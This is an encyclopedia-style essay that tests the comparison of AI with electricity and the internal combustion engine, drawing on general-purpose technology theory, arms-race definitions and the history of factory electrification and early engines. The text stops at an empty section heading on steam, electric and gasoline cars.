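# AI compared with electricity and the combustion engine: commercial spread or arms race?

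## The comparison, and what counts as an arms race

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that take intelligence when people do them. Politicians, officers and journalists often call its development an arms race, above all between the United States and China. Other writers, including economists and military scholars, compare AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine. Armed forces came to depend on both, but neither is a weapon, and on the usual account both spread through ordinary commerce. Several of these writers conclude that if AI is similar, "arms race" is the wrong name for what companies and governments are doing, and a government that treats it as an arms race may do harm.

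### Where the comparison comes from

In *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity in military affairs, Ding and Dafoe trace the comparison to two people who were talking about business. One of them, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly, wrote in the magazine in 2014 that "everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." He expected people to draw intelligence from a common utility, as much as they wanted and no more than they needed. The blog post *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014) reproduces the passage, including his forecast that this utility would be "supremely boring" even as it transformed the economy.

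Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, popularized the idea with a talk at Stanford's business school in early 2017. Electricity had transformed transport, manufacturing, farming and health care, and Lynch (2017), reporting the talk for the school, quotes Ng as saying he had "a hard time thinking of an industry" that AI would leave unchanged over the next several years. By January 2020, a Google search for the exact phrase "AI is the new electricity" returned about 37,000 hits, according to Ding and Dafoe.

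The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the comparison to the study of war. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) wrote that AI is "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon." He argues that engineers design a missile to do damage and a telephone to connect people, but electricity has no such single purpose. He calls it an "enabling" technology because it makes other technologies possible. AI belongs in the same category because the same underlying task has unrelated uses. Software that recognizes images can tag holiday photographs, identify products in a shop, or sort through drone video for Project Maven, a US military program.

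Horowitz focused more on the balance of power than on the phrase "arms race". If commercial firms kept leading the field and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones, he expected fast diffusion (the spread of a technology from its first makers to the people, firms and countries that use it). Fast diffusion would leave little first-mover advantage (a lasting gain for whoever develops or adopts a technology first). He also described the opposite case, in which the most important military uses have no civilian equivalent, or computing power costs so much that only the richest states and companies can keep up.

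A year later, Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, drew the conclusion about arms races in an article subtitled "The AI 'arms race' isn't one." She argued that the arms-race frame is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), in its introduction to the issue containing her article, called the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably not military.

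Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, gave the fullest version. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) borrows Kelly's line about electricity and Roff's criticism of the frame, then offers two separate arguments. The first is that AI is not a weapon, so a competition to develop it across the economy is a technology race, not an arms race. The second is that military AI spending was far too small to meet a test scholars use for arms races, which is based on military spending. If a state spent heavily on AI weapons, the second argument would fail, but AI would be just as general a technology.

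Scharre was responding to a phrase that people had used for opposite purposes. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned of a "global AI arms race" in an open letter against autonomous weapons. By 2020 the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, Will Roper, was speaking of a "digital arms race with China" to warn against falling behind. Scharre thought that talk of a race was itself risky, because armed forces that believe they are in one may skip tests. He had raised the same worry in his 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Killer Apps*. According to a later interview summary by Luisa Rodriguez, he prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organization whose culture can absorb the technology.

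People still dispute whether AI development is an arms race. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson (2026) answered in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the supposed race with China is neither a race nor worth running. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues more simply that technological competition between the United States and China involves far more than building arms. Some people reject the phrase "arms race" for reasons unrelated to the comparison with electricity. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast serves even the selfish interests of those who do it. That objection would hold even if AI were purely a weapon, so the historical cases can neither support nor weaken it.

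### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that keeps improving, that most of the economy uses, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg formalized the idea in a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. Until then, economists had mostly treated technology as a single number in an equation for output. The new approach let them ask why some inventions seem to matter so much more than others.

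Electricity shows all three marks. It improved for decades. Ding and Dafoe date the electric dynamo to 1871 and the steam turbine generator to 1884, and many refinements followed. Electricity became pervasive in lighting, communications, transport and machinery. It also depended on complementary innovation, meaning the further invention, skill or reorganization that a technology needs to deliver its full benefits. A factory owner who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor.

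The screw does not qualify, even though almost every industry uses it and it is "pervasive" in a loose sense. Ding and Dafoe, following the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues, separate the range of users from the variety of uses. The screw has a very wide range of users, but they all use it to fasten one part to another, whereas a computer can store records, calculate statistics and play films.

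Not everyone thinks this fine distinction holds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reviewed the book in which Lipsey and two co-authors list general-purpose technologies. Mokyr (2006), in *Economic Transformations*, found the internal combustion engine a "rather obvious" member. But the list also included ships, which only move things from one place to another, and left out the screw, which is part of nearly every mechanical device. He asked why the list included the wheel and the engine but not the pulley, the lever and the ball bearing.

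Alexander Field, another economic historian, went further and doubted that the category is useful. In 2008 he called the concept one of the most successful "memes" in recent economic history, which was partly a criticism. He later gave two examples to show that having many uses does not reliably make a technology important. The cotton gin had one use but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and has made very little difference.

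Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey replied to Field in a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They use six characteristics to define a general purpose technology, where Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used three. One of the additions is that nothing else can easily do the technology's job, which rules out the felt-tipped pen because a pencil will usually do. They see no difficulty in a narrow invention, such as the cotton gin, having large effects. They concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, like the line between an industry with few firms and one with many. Economists find those two classes useful even though nobody can say exactly how many firms separate them. They also point out that a technology can become general purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but people can argue about the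 years between.

The reply keeps the concept usable for economists, but it makes the label weaker evidence in an argument about AI. If technologies can be general-purpose to different degrees, then calling AI a general-purpose technology does not by itself show that it will spread as electricity did. To show that, one has to check whether AI shares the particular features that made electricity spread that way.

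General-purpose technologies are sometimes confused with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Ding and Dafoe note that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose. Their example is the aircraft, which kept improving and worked well with other inventions but had a limited variety of uses. Showing that AI has civilian uses is therefore not enough to show that it is comparable to electricity.

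*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI that produces text, images and code with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, but its effect on growth faded once everyone had one. The dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies, whose effects on growth last longer. The microscope stands for inventions that improve research itself. A technology can be both a dynamo and a microscope, and the combination matters here because a tool that speeds up research might also speed up research into improving the tool.

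### Arms race, security dilemma, commercial race

In everyday speech, an arms race can be any contest in which two sides keep trying to outdo each other. Scholars of war need a narrower definition, because otherwise every army that replaces its old rifles would count as being in an arms race. In this narrower sense, an arms race is abnormally fast growth in the military spending or forces of rival states, driven by each state's reaction to the other.

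The best-known test for an arms race is Michael Wallace's, from 1979, which Scharre applies to AI. Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations." The rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defense policies must depend heavily on each other. The growth must come from the military competition and not from domestic causes, so a shipbuilding program started to create jobs does not count. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. A budget that grows 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, one that grows 10% in a little over seven, and one that grows 25% in about three.

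Wallace built the test to find out whether arms races lead to war. For each dispute between major powers, he estimated how fast each side's military spending was rising and multiplied the two rates, so that the score would be high only when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race in this sense, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the 71 others.

Other scholars objected to both Wallace's index and his choice of disputes, as Sample (1997) recounts in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. One objection was that multiplying two states' growth rates does not reliably separate a mutual build-up from a lopsided one. If one state's spending grows by 25% and its rival's by an ordinary 5%, the product is 125, but if both states' spending grows by 10%, it is only 100. With a different measure and a larger set of disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became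 wars (26%), compared with 17 of the 204 that did not follow one (8%). The association remained but was much weaker than Wallace had found. His definition has therefore held up better than his index, and the 10% line is best treated as a rule of thumb.

Spending figures also don't show what a state gets for its money, and this difficulty matters more for AI. Because budgets miss changes in the quality of weapons, Green's *Economics of the Arms Race* defines an arms race as an upward adjustment in military stock and personnel that may be quantitative or qualitative. An army that updates the software in its existing drones may become much stronger with hardly any change in spending, and nobody can count AI systems from a satellite as they could count missile silos. Low spending is therefore good evidence against an arms race in Wallace's sense, but weaker evidence against one in Green's.

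States can also endanger one another without any unusual growth in budgets. In 1978, Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. If the others respond, everyone can end up worse off. Charles Glaser added that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may deter an attack, but the rival's reaction can cause trouble. Arming is sometimes still the sensible choice, though in other cases restraint or an arms-control agreement would serve the state better.

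Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly from fear of what France was doing, and it increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great military advantage. He thinks AI puts states in a similar position, so he does not claim that military AI is harmless, even though he denies that there is an arms race. Security dilemmas are more common than arms races, which are one costly form they can take.

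A commercial race is competition among firms for customers, patents or profit, in which several can succeed and latecomers can catch up. Horowitz suggested that competition in AI might be of this kind, like the late-19th-century contest in steel and chemicals. Firms may be ruthless, and many go bankrupt, but one firm's new product does not threaten another country's survival. The national stakes can still be very high. Scharre cites figures showing that from 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, and rose by 7% in Russia, which did not. Differences of that size arose without an arms race and eventually led to differences in military power.

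### The argument in premises

Put together from Horowitz, Roff and Scharre, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. General-purpose technologies spread through many commercial rivals.
3. A technology that spreads in that way has no single winner.
4. So the development of AI is not best read as an arms race.

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on what companies and their customers do with it. When Horowitz applied the label in 2018, he was writing about narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which played one board game. Today's frontier models, the most capable available, handle a far wider variety of work, so the label is easier to defend now. The evidence for it would be use across many industries, with companies reorganizing their work around AI as factories had to do for electricity.

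The claim about commercial rivals is partly true by definition, since a technology that failed to spread would not count as general-purpose. But history can test who spread the technology. The comparison rests on electric power between 1880 and 1930 and the combustion engine between 1860 and 1930, which show how many suppliers there were and how long they competed. The computer is a harder case because armed forces helped pay for it. Ding and Dafoe mention that the US Army Signal Corps played an important part in developing the transistor, though they add that other general-purpose technologies developed without military money.

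"No single winner" could refer to firms, countries or armies, and the answer may differ for each. The industrial rivalry between the United States, Germany and Britain is relevant to countries, and the way armed forces adopted electricity and engines is relevant to armies. Even people who accept the comparison disagree about armies. Horowitz saw a way that weaker militaries might catch up, while Ding and Dafoe deny that laggards inevitably do. If AI allows recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow, whereas an electrical company's lead would have shrunk.

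The three premises don't give the last step enough support. An arms race in Wallace's sense does not require a winner, and Scharre observes that the racers often spend enormous sums for little or no relative gain. General-purpose technologies can also be part of an arms race. The battleships that Britain and Germany built against each other before 1914 ran on steam, which is on most lists of such technologies. The conclusion can therefore apply only to AI's development as a whole, and there could still be an arms race in a particular weapon that uses AI. The battleships and the atomic bomb are examples of rival states meeting Wallace's conditions, and the military budgets and programs of 2026 are the place to look for evidence that states are meeting them in AI.

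## Electric power, 1880–1930: rival suppliers and slow-changing factories

The first years of electric power fit well with the claim that general-purpose technologies spread through many commercial rivals. Thomas Edison's company opened a generating station on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in September 1882 and sold current to nearby offices and shops for lighting. Other firms already sold arc lights, which were too bright for homes but suited streets and large halls. Thomson-Houston entered that business in 1883 and soon became one of the largest firms. George Westinghouse, who had made his fortune in railway brakes, set up an electric company in 1886. In Germany, Siemens & Halske had expanded from telegraphs into generators, and its great rival, AEG, began in 1883 with the German rights to Edison's patents. Armed forces also bought electrical equipment, but these companies competed mainly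 for business from cities, tramways and factories.

### The contest of currents

Edison's stations supplied direct current, which flows steadily in one direction. Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The choice mattered because long wires lose power as heat. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current (P = VI), but the power it loses is the square of the current times the wire's resistance (I²R). Raising the voltage tenfold therefore allows a wire to carry the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss.

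Thousands of volts is too much for a household lamp, so the supplier has to lower the voltage again near the customer. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around an iron core. A changing current in one coil produces a voltage in the other, and the number of turns in each coil determines whether that voltage is higher or lower. A steady current produces no voltage in the second coil, so transformers work only with alternating current, and in the 1880s engineers had no comparably cheap way to change the voltage of direct current. An Edison direct-current station running at about 110 volts could serve customers only within a mile or so, while an alternating-current station could be built beside a waterfall many miles from its customers.

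Direct current was still a sensible choice in the mid-1880s, because it had a good motor and alternating current did not. Devine's history of electric power in American factories, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), credits Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, with the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower. Sprague introduced them in 1885, and about 250 were running in American cities by late 1886. Edison's company encouraged its customers to buy them because motors used power in the daytime, when few people needed lamps.

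Nikola Tesla invented a practical alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse put it on sale four years later. It was smaller, lighter and cheaper than a direct-current motor of the same output and did not throw sparks. But operators could not vary its speed without spoiling its performance, so factories that needed many speeds had a good reason to stay with direct current.

Edison's side warned the public that high-voltage alternating current was deadly, and in 1890 New York State used a Westinghouse generator for the first execution by electric chair. Alternating current spread despite the campaign. In 1891 AEG and the Swiss company Oerlikon sent it about 175 kilometers, from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, and in 1895 a large alternating-current plant began operating at Niagara Falls. Engineers also built machines that converted alternating current to direct current, so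 a utility could supply its old direct-current customers from a distant station without replacing all their equipment.

Companies also changed sides. Edison's company had been the main champion of direct current, but its successor, General Electric, stayed in business and sold alternating current, which had beaten it. When a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, invited proposals in 1893, Devine recounts, Westinghouse and Siemens & Halske offered to generate direct current. General Electric offered alternating current and won with the most expensive bid.

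### From many companies to a few

Patent conflicts led the manufacturers to merge or share patents. Edison's company held the key American patent on the incandescent lamp, while Thomson-Houston had a strong position in arc lighting and alternating current. Neither could easily offer a city a complete system without risking a lawsuit. In 1892 the two companies merged to form General Electric, and Thomson-Houston's managers took charge. General Electric and Westinghouse kept suing each other until 1896, when they agreed to share patents. After that, a newcomer had to compete with two large companies that could use each other's inventions.

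The German industry also consolidated after a slump at the turn of the century. In 1903 Siemens & Halske combined its heavy electrical business with that of Schuckert, a weaker competitor, and AEG absorbed another rival at about the same time. Four companies in two countries were now well ahead of most other makers of electrical machinery. Competition was far from open, although none of the four could drive out the others.

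Selling the power itself was a local business. Companies competing in one city had to run separate wires along the same streets, and in the early years many did. The steam turbine made this arrangement look wasteful, because a turbine's cost per unit of power fell quickly with size. One large station could therefore undercut several small ones if it had enough customers to keep it busy. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, became president of the Chicago Edison Company in 1893 and found those customers by buying smaller utilities and joining their markets into one system.

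Insull also argued publicly that electricity supply was a natural monopoly and that states should regulate its prices. This was partly self-interest, since a regulated company was safer from new competitors and from a takeover by the city. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, dates state-regulated territorial monopolies, in which one company served a district and a public commission oversaw its prices, to 1907. Many American towns and German cities owned their utility instead. A household therefore usually had only one possible supplier, either a private company or the local government.

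Large industrial customers could also buy their own generators. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in American factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities. Factories switched because utility power had become cheaper and more widely available, but utilities were limited in what they could charge big factories, which could go back to generating their own.

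Nobody ended up owning electricity, partly because sellers competed. Competition mattered most in the 1880s, when a new company could still enter the market with a better machine. Later, manufacturers shared patents, and public authorities regulated or owned much of the supply. But by the late 1920s a few holding companies, including Insull's, controlled much of the private American industry across state lines, where state commissions had little power over them. The premise that a general-purpose technology "spreads through many commercial rivals" therefore fits the start of this history better than the end.

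### Four ways to drive a factory

Factories changed more slowly than the suppliers of electric power. Around 1880 a typical American factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fires spread.

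Before electricity, the power source in effect determined where everything in a factory went. All the shafting turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. A broken line shaft stopped work in the whole room, and a broken engine could stop it in the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and workers had to fill thousands of small oilers every day.

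The earliest electric factories, from 1883 on, kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At Taftville, Connecticut, a textile company put motors in the basement of its mill, beside the engines they replaced, and connected them by belt to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another 500. The mill gained access to power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

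In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops or departments. The winning bid for the Columbia mill also used group drive, with 17 motors hung from the ceiling, where they took up no floor space. Group drive let a manager switch off one department while the rest kept working. It also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power with belts.

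The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the line shafts disappeared. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. The machines in a group rarely all work at full power at once, so a shared motor can be much smaller than the combined size of separate motors, each of which must handle its own machine's maximum load. Unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926.

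### Why a new motor was not enough

At first, salesmen promised that electricity would save coal. The savings seemed likely to be large because turning the shafts could use a third to three-quarters of a steam engine's power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total cost by less than 1%. The whole cost of driving the machines, including equipment and maintenance, was probably closer to 5% of production cost than 10%, so lower power costs alone gave factory owners little reason to switch quickly.

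The larger gains came from changes the owner could make once the shafts were gone. Workers could arrange machines in the order a product needed them, so materials moved through the building without repeatedly doubling back. With the ceiling clear, a crane could carry heavy parts to any machine. Walls and roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up tons of shafting. The rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a department. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

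Manufacturers who switched to electric drive considered the power bill almost irrelevant. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power as belts and shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. These reports came from technical meetings attended by many enthusiasts, so they probably overstate what an ordinary factory gained.

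The motors spread over three decades, as the figures that Devine assembled show.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam engines driving machinery directly (million horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | 0.5 | 8.0 | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 12.0 | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 11.5 | 187 |
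| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 | 6.9 | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1909, after electric drive had proved itself, American factories added about 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors, but they also added about 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines that drove machinery directly. Electricity's later share of factory horsepower somewhat overstates how much of the work it did, because unit drive needs a lot of spare motor capacity. A factory with 78% of its horsepower in motors did not necessarily do 78% of its work with them.

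Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by an average of 3.1% a year from then into the 1950s. In the 1920s alone, it grew by more than 5% a year. Output per unit of capital had been falling for 40 years but began to rise around 1919, as one would expect if factories were getting more out of the same buildings and machines.

The timing fits, but other things changed at the same time. Large companies run by salaried managers were learning to coordinate production. The Ford Motor Company, for example, cut the time it took to turn ore at the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4 within about five years in the early 1920s. New limits on immigration also made workers scarcer, which gave employers more reason to save labor. National averages cannot separate these causes. Some were also connected, since a factory tied to line shafts would have struggled to organize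 its work as Ford did.

### Why it took forty years

The Stanford economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer." Economists were then puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were everywhere. David thought they had forgotten how long electricity took. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites his figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, about two decades after Edison's lamp. In a companion essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, David imagined an observer in 1900 complaining that dynamos (electric generators) could be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics."

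David attributed the adoption lag, the time between a technology's first practical use and its wide, productive use, mainly to the fact that old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building and a serviceable steam engine would lose money by scrapping them, even if electric power was the better choice for a new factory. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries that were growing quickly and needed new buildings anyway. Elsewhere, owners often added motors to their existing shafts, so they bought more equipment without getting the full benefit of electric power.

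Other obstacles also slowed the change. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper relative to other goods only after about 1914. Architects and engineers had to learn, one building at a time, how to lay out a factory without shafts. Toolmakers had to redesign machine tools built for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Utilities tried to speed up the change. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, since few of its customers would work out the new layouts alone.

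In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) later extended the argument to other general-purpose technologies, whose complementary innovations usually take decades to put in place. Productivity may even suffer in the meantime, because companies spend money on approaches that fail.

This explanation is persuasive, but for a long time economists could check it only against totals for whole industries or the whole country, because the government had destroyed the original census returns from individual factories. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used North Carolina labor department reports, which listed the workers, machinery and power sources of named factories each year. The、data cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, with 5,426 yearly observations. Over that period, the share of mills using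 electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

A simple comparison of electric mills with the others could mislead, because a well-run mill might have been productive before it bought a motor. Damron deals with this by using fixed effects, which give each mill its own baseline:

y_it = α + β·Electric_it + γ_i + γ_t + ε_it

Here y_it is the logarithm of output or productivity in mill i in year t, and Electric_it is 1 if the mill used electricity that year and 0 if it did not. γ_i accounts for permanent differences between mills, such as location, γ_t accounts for whatever affected all mills that year, such as the price of cotton, and ε_it is chance variation. The number of interest, β, measures how much a mill's output or productivity changed after it electrified, compared with mills that did not switch at that time.

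β was 0.128 for output, a rise of about 14%, and 0.103 for output per worker, or about 11%. For total factor productivity, which is output compared with workers, spindles and horsepower taken together, it was 0.086, or about 9%. The reports did not record the value of output until 1912, so these estimates use between 2,356 and 2,633 of the 5,426 observations. The margin of error on total factor productivity is wide, from about 1% to about 17%. Fixed effects also cannot separate the effect of motors from that of a better manager hired in the same year. Even so, this is much better evidence than the reports from engineers' meetings, and it points to a smaller gain than they did.

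Electrified mills used more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explained little of their gain in productivity. The mills also did not start running night shifts or make noticeably finer goods. Damron concludes that they must have arranged the work better, although the reports did not record how the machines were laid out. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water were only about 3% more productive, and that 3% could easily be chance. This supports the view that a partial change brought little benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because it compares different mills rather than the same mills over time.

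Some mills waited 20 years to electrify despite the apparently large gains, partly because of what they already owned. Mills that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than mills that ran only on water. Water power cost almost nothing once the dam and wheel were in place, so those owners had the least to gain by switching. New mills are clearer evidence because they had no old engine to replace. Of the 136 that appeared after 1919, all but 19 used electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

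Damron also collected reports from factories in other industries. Those within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometers away, but those 30 to 70 kilometers away were not. Many owners could not have bought electricity because no line reached them, and building their own power plant would have cost far more than buying a motor.

The evidence on finance is the least certain. In 1915 corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than factories with a single owner. Within the same industry the gap was about 9 points, and among factories with similar amounts of capital it was about 3. Damron suggests corporations found it easier to raise money. That is plausible in a region with few banks, but owners who planned a large, expensive factory may have formed a corporation for that purpose.

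Damron's mills support David's account of why owners waited, but the mills that did electrify did not need decades to benefit. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Martin Fiszbein and colleagues, compares industries and counties across the United States from 1890 to 1940, using their distance from early hydroelectric plants, and also finds rapid, lasting gains in output per worker. Much of the forty-year lag, then, was the time it took for owners to adopt electricity and for wires to reach them. A factory that could get power and afford a new building could move years ahead of its neighbors, but the neighbors could later buy the same motors and copy the layout.

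### Doubts about the standard account

Some economists doubt that electricity was a general-purpose technology. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested it against the usual criteria, using patents that publicly traded American companies held in the 1920s. According to Petralia (2018), they concluded that it did not qualify. But their sample began about 40 years after the first power stations and left out inventors who did not work for such companies.

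Others have answered them. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) argues that patents are the wrong evidence for effects on productivity. It finds that Swedish industries that used electricity for several purposes came to use energy more productively. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017) (GPT stands for "general-purpose technology") does use patents, but from 1860 to 1930, and finds that electricity meets the criteria. The answer seems to depend heavily on which patents one counts, so patent evidence is a poor reason either to drop electricity from the list or to be very sure of the list.

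Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) raise a more serious challenge in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* They accept that electricity was widely used but deny that it brought a general rise in productivity. They compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. Outside the United States, electricity use grew along similar paths but productivity did not, and they found no clear acceleration in German productivity. Even in the United States, they judged the lasting improvement to be mild compared with the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s.

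They then looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than output in 79 of them. But the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.57 when they used a broader measure of productivity that included the effect of capital, though they still called it mild. The period was short and unusual because it covered only five years in the middle of a depression, and a factory that rebuilt its floor in 1930 might not have shown the full benefit by 1935.

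The weak British correlation is also roughly what one would expect from Devine's history. If the gain comes from rearranging the work, two industries can buy the same extra electricity and get very different results, depending on what their managers do with it. This explanation reconciles the account of the factories with the British data, but it makes the account less useful for forecasting. The number of motors or kilowatt-hours is a poor guide to who will benefit, and a country could build power stations as fast as its rivals and still fall behind them in output.

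## The combustion engine, 1860–1930: many makers and many uses

A steam engine burns fuel under a boiler, and the steam pushes a piston in a cylinder. An internal combustion engine burns the fuel inside the cylinder, so it needs no boiler. In the usual four-stroke version, the piston moves out and draws in a mixture of air and fuel, then moves back and compresses it. A spark ignites the mixture, and the hot gas drives the piston out again. The piston then moves back and pushes out the burnt gas. Only one stroke in four produces power, so a heavy flywheel keeps the engine turning through the other three.

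The internal combustion engine needed no boiler, which mattered most to people who used power only occasionally. A steam engine takes time to build up pressure and burns fuel for as long as it holds it. This suited factories that ran day and night, as Technics History's *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) explains, but not small workshops. For about 25 years, most internal combustion engines were stationary and served such customers.

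### Engines for small workshops

Inventors had demonstrated internal combustion engines since the 1820s, but they lacked a cheap, suitable fuel. According to Lawton's *Some Early Internal Combustion Engines*, coal gas solved this problem once most towns had it for lighting. Only two of the seven early engines Lawton describes succeeded commercially. Étienne Lenoir introduced one of them in Paris in 1860. It drove printing presses, water pumps and machine tools, but became rough and noisy with long use. Grace's Guide puts the number built at fewer than 500.

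Nikolaus Otto, a German salesman who had taught himself engineering, and his partner Eugen Langen produced the other. They showed it at the Paris exposition of 1867. It looked unremarkable, but a demonstration showed that it used half as much gas as other engines of the same power. According to Old Machine Press' *Otto-Langen Atmospheric Engine* (2018), this won it the grand prize. Otto's four-stroke engine of 1876 got more work out of the same fuel by compressing the mixture before igniting it. Otto patented the design, but in 1886 a German court cancelled the patent because a French engineer, Alphonse Beau de Rochas, had described the four-stroke cycle in 1862. After that, any German manufacturer could build four-stroke engines.

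Franz Reuleaux, the engineer who designed the clutch in Otto and Langen's engine, thought gas engines could help small businesses survive. In *The Economic and Social Significance of Gas Motors (1870s)*, he argued that only people with capital could buy and run a huge steam engine, and he saw the gas motor as an affordable alternative. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had worked on the product, but small firms did buy gas engines. Electric motors later took over much of this market.

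### Cars, boats, tractors and aircraft

An engine that runs on town gas has to stay near a gas pipe. Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach, who had both worked for Otto's company, built a light, fast engine that ran on liquid fuel. The Henry Ford's *Selden Patent Lawsuit Collection* (2016) lists lantern slides that date Daimler's first motor to 1884 and his motor bicycle to about 1885, the same year as Karl Benz's motor tricycle. Daimler soon put engines in boats as well, and his company sold a truck in 1896.

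Rudolf Diesel's engine ignites fuel without a spark, by compressing air until it is hot enough to set the fuel alight. This saves fuel but requires a strong, heavy engine. De Gaffigny's handbook *Gas and Petroleum Engines* omits Diesel's motor because, according to a note dated May 1898, nobody had yet proved it practicable. Diesel engines went into power plants and ships long before they became common in trucks.

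Each use needed its own complementary innovations. A gasoline engine works well only within a narrow range of speeds, so a car needs gears between the engine and the wheels. Émile Levassor's sliding gearbox of 1891 was crude but made the gasoline car possible. Cars and trucks also needed decent roads, and bicycle manufacturers such as Albert Pope had started campaigning for these before many people owned a car, as Rhodes recounts in *Car Wars* (2014). Boats didn't need roads or gears for hills, and could carry a heavier engine. Weight was the main problem for aircraft. The Wright brothers' engine of 1903 had an aluminum crankcase, when most engine makers used iron.

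Fuel was cheap at first because gasoline was a by-product of making kerosene for lamps. By the 1910s there were too many cars for that supply. In 1913 Standard Oil of Indiana began using heat and pressure to break heavier oils into gasoline, which roughly doubled the amount it could get from a barrel. That year Ford also introduced the moving assembly line for its Model T and cut the time to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. Several industries had to change before most families could use the engine, and no single company or government directed all the changes.

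### Steam, electric and gasoline cars

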